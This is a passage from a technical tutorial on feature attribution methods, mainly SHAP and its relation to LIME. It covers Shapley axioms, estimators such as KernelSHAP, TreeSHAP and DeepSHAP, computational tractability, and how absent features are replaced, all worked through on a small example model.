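But the values the weights settle on still depend on the kernel and the parts. Even when we used every possible pattern in the small model, D moved from first place to fourth. For images, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's weights for smooth models come to resemble sums of the model's gradients over each patch, averaged along a path of altered images. Those sums also change if the analyst draws the patches differently.

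Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME can credit irrelevant features even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. Their example is a model that uses only X₁ and X₂ when X₆ is negative, and only X₃ and X₄ when X₆ is positive. If X₆ is negative for the input being explained, X₃ and X₄ don't affect the output near that input. But X₆ is positive in some of the altered copies LIME creates, and X₃ and X₄ affect the output for those copies, so LIME can credit them.

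Whether this is an error depends on how large a neighbourhood the explanation should cover. If the user wants to know only what matters while X₆ stays negative, any weight on X₃ or X₄ is misleading. Drawing more samples from the same neighbourhood will only make LIME produce that weight more consistently.

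## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as their payoff, which it divides among them using a rule from game theory. The rule sets how much each combination of features counts, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a kernel width. The analyst still has to decide what to give the model in place of an absent feature.

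### Features as players

A cooperative game assigns a worth v(S) to every set S of players, and the empty set is worth 0. Suppose three firms earn 12 million if they all work together and nothing otherwise. These figures define the game but don't determine how the firms should split the money. Lloyd Shapley proposed a general rule in 1953, now called the Shapley value. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

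To explain a prediction, we let the features be the players. The worth of a set of features is the change in the model's output when those features become known and the rest stay unknown:

v(S) = f(S) − f(∅)

Here f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, and f(∅) is the reference output, when no features are known. The value of the full feature set is therefore the difference between the prediction and the reference output, and SHAP divides this difference among the features. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's expected output given the known values, but other definitions are possible and give different games.

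Statisticians had used the idea long before SHAP. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, who used it to divide the variance explained by a linear regression among its predictors. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) with applying it to single predictions.

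Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to correct methods that ignore one feature at a time. In their example, the logical expression "1 OR 1", the result is still certain to be 1 if we hide either value, so these methods assign no importance to either. If we instead start out knowing neither value, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. Learning that one value is 1 raises it to 1, and learning the other adds nothing. Each value is equally likely to be learned first, so each gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8. In the small model f = 12ABC + 5D, removing one feature at a time gives too much credit instead, because it counts the product's 12 three times.

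### Averaging over orderings

To find a feature's Shapley value, we add the features one at a time, starting from none, and record how much the output changes when the feature in question arrives. This change is its marginal contribution. It may depend on which features are already there, so we average it over all the orders in which the features could arrive. With n features, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

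The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Those features can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the features after i can be ordered in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S.

For one feature out of five, the weights are:

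| Features already present | Number of such sets | Weight of each set | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

A feature is equally likely to arrive first, second, third, fourth or last, so each set size gets the same total weight. The empty set and the set of all the other features get the largest individual weights because each is the only set of its size.

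### The small model with absent features set to 0

The model predicts 17 when all five features equal 1. If absent features take the value 0, the reference output is 0, so we divide the whole 17 among the features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* calls this kind of calculation Baseline Shapley, because each absent feature takes its value from one fixed baseline input.

Feature A adds 12 if B and C are already present, and otherwise adds nothing. A, B and C are equally likely to come last of the three, so A adds 12 in a third of the orderings and its score is 12/3 = 4. The formula also gives 4, because B and C are both present in one set of two features, two sets of three and one set of four, and these sets have a total weight of 1/30 + 2/20 + 1/5 = 1/3.

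By the same reasoning, B and C each score 4. D raises the output by 5 whenever it is added, so it scores 5, and E scores 0 because it never changes the output. The scores 4, 4, 4, 5 and 0 sum to 17.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that Shapley values can also be computed in two steps. We first split the payoff into a separate contribution from each combination of features, beyond what its smaller combinations contribute. We then divide each contribution equally among the features involved, because the interaction would not exist if any one of them were missing. The small model has only two contributions, 12 from A, B and C together and 5 from D alone. For "1 OR 1", each value contributes 1/4 alone and the pair contributes −1/4, which again leaves 1/8 each.

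LIME's weight for A was 12p², where p is the probability of keeping each feature. LIME's user picks one neighbourhood size, which fixes p. The Shapley value instead averages 12p² over all values of p from 0 to 1, which gives 4.

### The uniqueness theorem

Shapley derived his rule from axioms, conditions a fair division should meet. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version has four. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Players who contribute equally to every set must get equal shares (symmetry). A player who never contributes must get nothing (dummy). If we add two games together, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of its shares in the two games (additivity). According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, only one rule satisfies Shapley's axioms.

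The small model shows why. Its game is the sum of two games, one worth 12 when A, B and C are all present and one worth 5 when D is present. In the first game, D and E get nothing by the dummy axiom, so A, B and C must get 4 each by symmetry and efficiency. In the second, D must get all 5. Additivity then requires adding each feature's shares from the two games, so the axioms allow only one division. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof, which works the same way because every game is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games like these two.

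Lundberg and Lee start from different conditions. They consider explanations of the form g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ′, where φ₀ is the reference output and zᵢ′ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME's linear surrogates also have this form. Lundberg and Lee then require three properties:

| Property | Requirement | In the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | φ₀ and the scores of the parts present in the input add up to the prediction | 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 0 = 17 |
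| Missingness | A part that is missing from the original input scores 0 | No effect, because all five features are present |
| Consistency | If the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every set rises or stays the same, its score does not fall | Replacing 12ABC with 24ABC cannot lower A's score |

LIME's equal-weight surrogate lacks local accuracy because it predicted 11 instead of 17. Missingness covers only features that are absent from the input, such as a word that does not occur in the document, so it does not apply to E, which is present but unused.

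Of these properties, consistency does the most to determine how the prediction is divided. It applies in both directions, so if a feature's contributions stay exactly the same, its score must too. Suppose we gave unused features nothing and split the prediction equally among the others. Kumar and colleagues describe this rule, which meets all of Shapley's axioms except additivity. It gives A, B, C and D 4.25 each. If we then replaced 12ABC with 24ABC, D's score would rise to 7.25, which violates consistency because D still adds exactly 5 wherever it comes in the order.

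Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties. It rests on Peyton Young's 1985 result, which characterises the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and a condition like consistency, without the additivity axiom. Avoiding additivity is an advantage. A game theory textbook that Kumar and colleagues quote calls it "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms.

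But the theorem is incorrect as stated. Lundberg and Lee claimed that consistency implies symmetry, so they didn't need to assume symmetry separately. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, which they published a year earlier (2016), had listed it as a separate assumption. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a method that removes the features in one fixed order and scores each by how much the output drops when it is removed. In the small model, removing them alphabetically gives A 12, B and C 0, D 5 and E 0. These scores sum to 17, and the method has all three properties, yet it treats A differently from B and C only because A was removed first.

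Van Batenburg restores uniqueness by adding symmetry and applying both symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input. Shapley values are already symmetric, so the correction doesn't change any SHAP value, but users have to accept equal treatment as a further assumption. Some researchers reject this assumption. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to average only over certain orderings, such as those in which causes are added before their effects.

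### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees a unique attribution for a given game, but the analyst still has to choose the game and judge whether the theorem's properties are the ones a user needs.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* argues that researchers have defined the game in so many ways that the uniqueness result is "meaningless". This seems too strong, because once an analyst has chosen a game, only one division satisfies the theorem's properties. But two analysts can accept the same properties, explain the same prediction and correctly report different SHAP values, for example because they chose different reference outputs.

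The game also depends on which output we explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and its final yes-or-no decision. They found that the explanations could differ in the signs of the scores and in which feature mattered most.

A feature's SHAP value can change sign when the model's output is expressed in log-odds instead of probability, even if the model has only one feature. Suppose such a model gives a loan applicant a 0.60 probability of repaying. In the reference group, 80% of people have a probability of 0.80 and 20% have a probability of 0.001. The group's average probability is 0.64, so the feature's SHAP value is −0.04. In log-odds, the applicant is at 0.41 and the group average is −0.27, so the SHAP value is +0.68. The sign changes because the very low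 probabilities pull the average down much further on the log-odds scale.

Scores with these properties may still not tell users what they need to know, such as what a loan applicant should change to get approved. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. The average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x scores +2. Because their x is above average and has a positive score, they might conclude that raising it would help. But 2 is the highest output the model can give, so any change to x would lower it.

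When the reference is an average, the scores explain why the model produced this output rather than the average one. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no real case with the average output. In the small model, for example, no input produces the average output of 4.

The size of a score can also be hard to interpret. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times another's score is ten times as important. In SHAP, a value of 7.2 is literally an average marginal contribution of 7.2 in the units of the model's output. The second question has no general answer. For example, D scores 5 and A scores 4, but at the all-ones input, switching off D lowers the output by 5, while switching off A lowers it by 12.

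### What one number per feature hides

A's score of 4 doesn't correspond to anything A does on its own, because its marginal contribution is always either 0 or 12. A different model could have the same SHAP values with a very different structure. All three models below give an output of 17 at the all-ones input and scores of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 0 with absent features set to 0:

| Model | Output without A | Output without A and B | Output without A, B and C |
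|---|---|---|---|
| 12ABC + 5D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4AB + 4AC + 4BC + 5D | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4A + 4B + 4C + 5D | 13 | 9 | 5 |

The scores match the effects of removing features only for the third model. The scores can't distinguish the models because a five-player game has 31 worths, one for each non-empty set of players, and the Shapley values reduce them to five numbers.

The loss matters if someone uses the scores to decide which features to keep. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) considers adding players one at a time in the order that gives the highest average worth along the way. It proves that, with three or more players, we can alter any game so that this best order changes while every Shapley value stays the same, so no ranking based on Shapley values alone can find the best order in every game.

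Averaging can also hide the direction of an effect. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, fever raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Although this value is positive, curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5.

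A feature that affects the prediction still scores 0 if its positive and negative contributions cancel exactly. For example, f = 12AB − 6A outputs 6 when A and B are both 1, and setting A to 0 lowers the output to 0. But A contributes −6 if it is added before B and +6 if it is added after, and these average to a score of 0. The dummy axiom gives every unused feature a score of 0, but a score of 0 doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature.

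*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature crucial to the prediction scores 0, while the feature with the largest absolute score plays no part in formal explanations of the prediction or in changes to the input that would alter the prediction. These examples prove that such failures are possible, but they don't show how common the failures are in trained models.

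### From single predictions to a global plot

The usual global summary of SHAP values is their average absolute size. For feature j and m predictions, it is

Iⱼ = (1/m) · ( |φⱼ(x₁)| + |φⱼ(x₂)| + … + |φⱼ(xₘ)| )

A global importance plot draws Iⱼ as a bar for each feature, with the longest at the top.

In the small model with absent features set to 0, A scores 4 in the one-eighth of the data where A, B and C are all 1, and 0 in the rest. Its bar is therefore 0.5 long, as are those of B and C. D scores 5 in half of the data, so its bar is 2.5 long. D looks five times as important as A, although for the all-ones input D scored 5 and A scored 4. The plot describes the average case correctly but gives little sign that A, B and C together supply most of the output in one case out of eight.

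The formula uses absolute values because positive and negative scores can cancel. Lundberg and Lee show that if we treat the features of a linear model as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. These differences average to 0 over the data used to calculate the mean, so without absolute values every bar would have zero length.

Dropping the signs has a cost, however. Suppose a credit model adds 4 points for a high income, subtracts 4 for a high debt and subtracts 11 for a past bankruptcy. Half of the applicants have a high income, half have a high debt, and one in ten has been bankrupt. With the average applicant as the reference, the SHAP values are:

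| Feature | When it applies | When it does not | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| High debt | −2 | +2 | 2 |
| Past bankruptcy | −9.9 | +1.1 | About 2 |

The three bars are almost the same length. They don't show that income raises the credit score while debt lowers it, or that bankruptcy changes a few people's scores a lot and everyone else's a little.

Plotting the individual values keeps this information. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a model of 2,000 decision trees that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew each explanation as a column of red segments for positive scores and blue segments for negative ones, then placed similar explanations side by side. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, which led them to suspect that many people had reported a joint income instead of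 their own. Checking that suspicion would require information about how the census recorded incomes, which the plot doesn't show.

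## How SHAP values are computed

An exact SHAP calculation needs the model's output for every set of known features. Each of M features is either known or unknown, so there are 2^M sets. The small model has 32 sets, a model with 20 features has about a million, and one with 30 has more than a billion. If each output takes a thousandth of a second, the calculation for 30 features takes about 12 days. It takes a hundred times as long if the analyst also averages each output over 100 background rows (data rows that supply values for the unknown features).

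Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP estimate SHAP values from a sample of the feature sets rather than evaluating all of them, and they work with any black box. TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP instead use the internal structure of a decision tree or a neural network.

### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orderings of the features, and permutation sampling averages over a random selection of those orderings. The analyst supplies the model, the input and a rule for filling in absent features. In the small model with absent features set to 0, the ordering B, D, A, E, C gives marginal contributions of 0, 5, 0, 0 and 12. Each ordering takes M + 1 model calls and gives a contribution for every feature. An older version that Lundberg and Lee describe samples separately for each feature, so it can't share calls between features.

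Permutation sampling works with any model. Its scores are correct on average, but a single run has sampling error when interactions between features make a feature's contribution depend on which features were added before it. A adds 12 in a third of the orderings and nothing in the rest, so its contribution has a standard deviation of about 5.7. The standard error of A's score is about 0.57 after 100 orderings and half that after 400. D adds 5 in every ordering, so a single ordering gives its score exactly.

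Adding up the scores does not reveal this error. The contributions in any ordering add up to 17, so the estimates do too, even when they come only from the single ordering above, which gives C all 12 points of the product.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP is LIME's weighted regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee asked which settings of LIME's objective would make the surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values. Their theorem keeps the squared error, drops the penalty on complexity and gives each set S of known features the weight

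π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S and C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With five features, a set of one gets 4/(5 × 1 × 4) = 0.2 and a set of two gets 4/(10 × 2 × 3), or about 0.067. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper.

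The table compares this Shapley kernel with the weights that the LIME package gives five categorical columns at its default width:

| Features known | Number of sets | Shapley kernel | LIME's default kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | 0.41 |

The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, which gives them infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at those two points. Its intercept must therefore equal the reference output, and its scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference output. In practice, the software imposes these two conditions as equations and fits the remaining sets by weighted least squares.

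LIME gives a copy less weight the more features it loses, whereas the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a copy that keeps only one feature gets the same weight as a copy that loses only one, although it is much further from the input. With five features, the copies that keep one show what each feature does alone, and the copies that keep four show how the output changes when each feature is removed. KernelSHAP is local only in the sense that it explains one prediction, because its copies cover the whole range between the reference and the input.

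The small model shows what the kernel adds to the two conditions. All three fits below use every set, with absent features set to 0:

| Fit | A, B and C (each) | D | E | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no conditions | 3 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Equal weights, exact at both ends | 3.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 17 |
| Shapley kernel, exact at both ends | 4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |

Forcing the scores to sum to 17 does not by itself produce Shapley values. With equal weights, the fit gives E a nonzero score, even though the model never uses E. Only the last row matches the averages over orderings.

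If KernelSHAP uses all the sets of features, it is exact and takes time of order 2^M + M³ for M features, where the M³ term is the time needed to solve the regression. With more than about 15 or 20 features, it samples the sets, favouring those with high weights, and gives an estimate. Lundberg and Lee also simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent when they fill in absent ones.

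Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. In 200 runs at each sample size, KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than the older sampling method to reach the same accuracy, because it uses each call to estimate every feature's score. LIME's scores could differ significantly from the SHAP values, as expected, because LIME's regression has a different solution.

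### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes scores for decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests. It needs the trees themselves, including the number of training rows that reached each branch. If a tree splits on a known feature, the calculation follows the branch that the input takes. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. Suppose inputs reach a leaf with the value 12 only when A, B and C are all 1, and half of the training rows go each way at every split. If only A is known and it is 1, a quarter of the weight reaches the leaf, which contributes 3 to the output.

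Repeating this for every set would take time of order TLM2^M, for M features and T trees with up to L leaves each. The 2018 paper *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* proposed an algorithm that replaces the repetition with one pass down each tree. The algorithm tracks what proportion of all feature sets, grouped by size, flows into each branch. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives its running time as order TLD², where D is the maximum depth. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each, a depth of 4 and 30 features, the first expression is about 50 trillion and the second is 25,600.

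The scores are exact, apart from rounding, for the game that these branching rules define. Another version fills in absent features from a background dataset, which defines a different game, and its scores are exact for that game. Explaining n predictions with m background rows takes time proportional to mn if done directly, but *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a preprocessing step that reduces this to m + n.

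Analysts sometimes train a tree ensemble to imitate another kind of black box and then run TreeSHAP on the imitation, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes. The resulting SHAP values are exact only for the imitation, so any difference between the two models can distort the explanation of the original model without the analyst noticing.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP quickly approximates SHAP values for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each unit's activation on the input with its activation on a reference input. For each simple component of the network, DeepSHAP computes SHAP values and divides them by the change in the component's inputs. This gives multipliers, which measure the change in output per unit of change in input. DeepSHAP then combines the multipliers backwards through the network using the chain rule, much as training software computes gradients.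 This takes roughly one forward and one backward pass for each reference, instead of thousands of model calls.

Lundberg and Lee's derivation assumes that the features are independent and that the network is close to linear. For a linear model, the scores are exact. Sarpong and Commey state that they are also exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.) The small model contradicts this. For inputs of 0 and 1, these two networks both compute 12ABC:

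12 · ReLU(A + B + C − 2)

12 · ReLU(A + B + 2C − 3)

With a baseline of 0, the input to the ReLU in the first network rises by 3 and the output rises by 12, so the multiplier is 4 and A, B and C get 4 each. In the second network, the input to the ReLU rises by 4, so the multiplier is 3. A and B get 3 each, and C gets 6 because its coefficient is 2. The Shapley values are 4, 4 and 4 for both networks, because both give the same output for every set. DeepSHAP matches them only for the first network. Its scores add up to 12 in both cases, but they depend on how the network is wired as well as on what it computes.

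### When exact SHAP values are tractable

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, examine which models besides those handled by TreeSHAP allow a fast, exact calculation. They use Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, which is based on conditional expectations. They prove that when the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. In the proof, they calculate the SHAP values of M features from averages taken under altered feature probabilities. The number of averages needed is proportional to M.

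When features are independent, exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, the same computation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. The result for logistic regression applies to SHAP values for the predicted probability. SHAP values for the log-odds are easy to compute because the log-odds are a linear function of the features.

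Dependence between features makes SHAP values hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that outputs one of its features. The data come from a naive Bayes distribution, in which the other features depend on that one and are otherwise independent. Deciding whether a SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is then NP-hard. Computing SHAP values is also #P-hard if the distribution is just the rows of a dataset. A single pass over the rows gives the average output, but SHAP needs a separate average for every combination of known values.

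This last result also applies to TreeSHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that its branching rules don't always reproduce the conditional expectation it was designed to compute, so its scores can be exact for a different quantity. They also show that no correction could fix this in polynomial time unless the hard counting problems can be solved in polynomial time too. These are worst-case results for growing numbers of features, however, and a logistic regression with ten features can still be explained by listing all 1,024 sets.

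### More accuracy from the same number of calls

For models without a shortcut, recent methods aim for smaller errors from a fixed number of model calls. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, change which sets KernelSHAP samples. With 100 features, KernelSHAP's basic rule draws sets of 1 or 99 features about 20% of the time. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws every set size equally often and corrects the regression weights to match. They prove that on the order of M log M model calls are enough to bring the fit close to the best possible one. Their bound on the error in the scores is looser when a weighted sum fits the model badly, as when features interact strongly.

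Musco and Witter divided the squared error of the estimated scores by the squared size of the true scores. On the Communities dataset, with ten model calls per feature, the average result was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP library and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. These averages correspond to typical errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the true scores. Across their experiments, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the squared error of the library version.

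Much of the library's advantage over basic KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling, which always evaluates a set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. In the Shapley formula for feature i, the output for a set that contains i and the output for its complement have equal weights and opposite signs, so only the difference between the two outputs affects the score. Paired sampling lets the regression separate this difference from whatever the outputs share, which cancels.

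Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses the sampled outputs to find the most important interactions, then adds to KernelSHAP's regression only those interactions that affect the differences. The table gives its mean squared error with roughly 100 calls per feature, alongside RegressionMSR, which fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs, runs TreeSHAP on them and corrects for what the trees miss:

| Estimator | Text model, 14 tokens, 1,440 calls (× 10⁻⁵) | Cancer data, 30 features, 2,281 calls (× 10⁻⁵) | Crime data, 101 features, 11,126 calls | Average rank over eight tests |
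|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 11 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 30 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so they can be compared within a column but not between columns. OddSHAP has the best average rank, but RegressionMSR does better on the text model.

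All of these methods decide how to sample before seeing any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of sets based on earlier results. It fits a statistical model with uncertainty estimates, then queries the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. On 14 tasks with budgets from 256 to 8,192 calls, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget, and in some cases matched OddSHAP with about half as many calls. Other estimators did better on a few tasks with 20 or fewer features.

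ShapleyOG takes extra computing time to choose the sets, up to about 15 minutes for 8,192 model calls on the larger tasks. OddSHAP therefore reached a given accuracy sooner when each call took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG was faster when a call took 0.1 seconds or more.

### Language models and long inputs

If each token of a prompt counts as a feature, a language model has many features, and each call to it is slow. At 100 calls per token, explaining one 1,000-token prompt would take 100,000 calls. *ShaplEIG* (2026), which describes the slower predecessor of ShapleyOG, notes that each call may also cost money if the model can only be used through a paid interface.

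The published error figures are weak evidence about prompts of this length. The text model that Fumagalli and colleagues tested had only 14 tokens, few enough for them to compute the true scores from all 16,384 sets. Their tests with 30 or more features used tree models, for which TreeSHAP can compute the true scores, but neural networks can behave differently. FFD-RD, an estimator that leaves out all interactions among five or more features, had the lowest error in their comparison on the cancer data, but on the text model its error was more than twice that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to high-order interactions, which they found negligible in the trees but strong in the neural networks.

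*TokenShapley* (2025) replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, whose Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. The scores describe the language model only as well as the nearest-neighbour model approximates it, and the same limit applies to a substitute built from trees.

When a language model chooses words at random, the same set of tokens can give a different output each time, so the contributions may not add up to the prediction. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two remedies. Storing the first output for each set and reusing it restores the sum and requires fewer model calls, but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several outputs per set makes the scores more stable, but doesn't restore the exact sum if the procedure draws new outputs each time it evaluates a set.

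### What more computation cannot change

Musco and Witter take the game as given and study only how to estimate its Shapley values. More model calls make the estimates more accurate. An analyst can gauge the remaining error by rerunning the estimator with new random seeds. If two features' scores differ by less than they vary between runs, their ranking is unreliable.

The estimates approach values that depend on the choice of game. The small model's totals of 17 and 13 come from different reference outputs, so taking more samples will not make them agree. Two exact algorithms can disagree for the same reason.

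SHAP scores depend on how many rows the background dataset has and which population they come from. Fumagalli and colleagues filled in absent features from 50 background rows for their tabular tests, and their true scores are exact for those 50 rows. If the rows are a random sample from a larger population, using more of them brings the scores closer to that population's. But if a rejected loan applicant wants to be compared with successful applicants and the bank uses all applicants as the background, a larger sample only makes the bank's comparison more precise.

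## What replaces a feature that has been removed

Most models can't run with an input missing. A credit model that takes income and age needs a number for both, so an analyst who wants its output "without income" has to replace income with another number. LIME and SHAP both make many such replacements for each explanation. The choice of replacement can change which feature ranks first, and can make the explanation assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

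### Three replacement rules

SHAP users mostly choose among three rules. Let x be the input to explain, and f(S) the output when only the features in the set S are known:

Fixed baseline: f(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Marginal removal: f(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional removal: f(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The known features keep their values from x under all three rules. A fixed baseline takes the other values from one chosen input, b. Marginal removal takes them from a random row of the data, X, and averages the output over many such rows. Conditional removal does the same, but only with rows that match x on the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional removal agree only when the features are independent.

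Some papers call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a different rule, which fills in absent features according to how the known ones causally affect them.

In the small model f = 12ABC + 5D, where E always equals D, the rules give these scores for the all-ones input:

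| Rule | Reference output | A, B and C (each) | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zeros | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Marginal removal | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

D ranks above A with the zero baseline but below A under the other two rules. Over the data, the term 5D averages 2.5 and the product averages 1.5. For the all-ones input they are 5 and 12, so that input differs from the average mainly in the product, and A, B and C share the product's 10.5-point increase.

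D and E split their credit under conditional removal because knowing the value of one reveals the value of the other. Learning that D is 1 raises the expected output from 4 to 6.5, and so does learning that E is 1. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets credit for the whole 2.5 increase, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orderings, so the credit for each averages 1.25.

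### Choosing a fixed baseline

According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), analysts often set the baseline to zero or to the mean of the data. With either choice, a feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores 0. If the baseline for the small model had A and B at 1 and the rest at 0, C would get all 12 points of the product. If the baseline for an image is black, no black pixel gets credit, even if the model depends on a dark shape.

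Filling in means can give a different result from averaging the outputs. The two agree in the small model because its formula only multiplies and adds independent features. But if f = x², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, the output at the mean is 0 while the average output is 1. Lundberg and Lee use mean values only as a further shortcut, which requires the model to be linear.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the average output as a reference because it is easier to interpret than a single auxiliary input, which can be arbitrary. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* instead recommends a fixed baseline and claims a uniqueness result for it. The user still has to supply the baseline, which is easiest when the question includes one, as when a rejected applicant asks why a particular neighbour got a loan.

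Marginal removal is equivalent to computing the scores for many fixed baselines and averaging them. In the small model, half of the possible baselines have A = 1, and A scores 0 against those. Against the other half, A scores 4, 6, 6 or 12, depending on the baseline values of B and C, for an average of 7. The average over all baselines is 3.5, as in the table. An analyst who keeps the individual results can see how much a score depends on the baseline.

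### Queries about inputs that cannot occur

Marginal removal combines values from different rows, and the combination may be impossible. If D is known to be 1 and E comes from a random row, half of the draws give the impossible pair D = 1 and E = 0. About a quarter of the queries for the small model are impossible in this way, if we count all 32 sets of known features equally. The proportion is a half with a baseline of zeros, and zero with conditional removal.

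LIME has the same problem, as its patterns with different values for D and E showed. For tables, its default sampling breaks even more correlations than marginal removal does, because marginal removal can take all the absent features from the same row. Lundberg and Lee list LIME among the methods that assume independent features. LIME's greyed-out patches and deleted words can also produce images and sentences unlike anything in the training data.

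Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate the problem with handwritten digits. Keeping some pixels of one digit and filling in the rest from other digits produces a jumble that no one would write. Models aren't trained on such images, so their outputs may not be sensible, and Frye and colleagues call explanations based on them a case of garbage in, garbage out.

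Adding 100(D − E) to the small model's formula shows how much these outputs can matter. D and E are equal in every row, so the model's predictions on the data don't change. But under marginal removal, D's score rises from 2.5 to 52.5 and E's falls from 0 to −50. Under conditional removal, both scores stay at 1.25.

Whether the large scores are misleading depends on how people will use the model. If D and E can never differ, the added term has no effect. If a faulty sensor could one day report them differently, the output could jump by 100, a risk that marginal removal reveals and conditional removal does not. An attacker can also mislead both LIME and SHAP by building a model that behaves differently on inputs outside the data, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020.

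### The causal case for marginal removal

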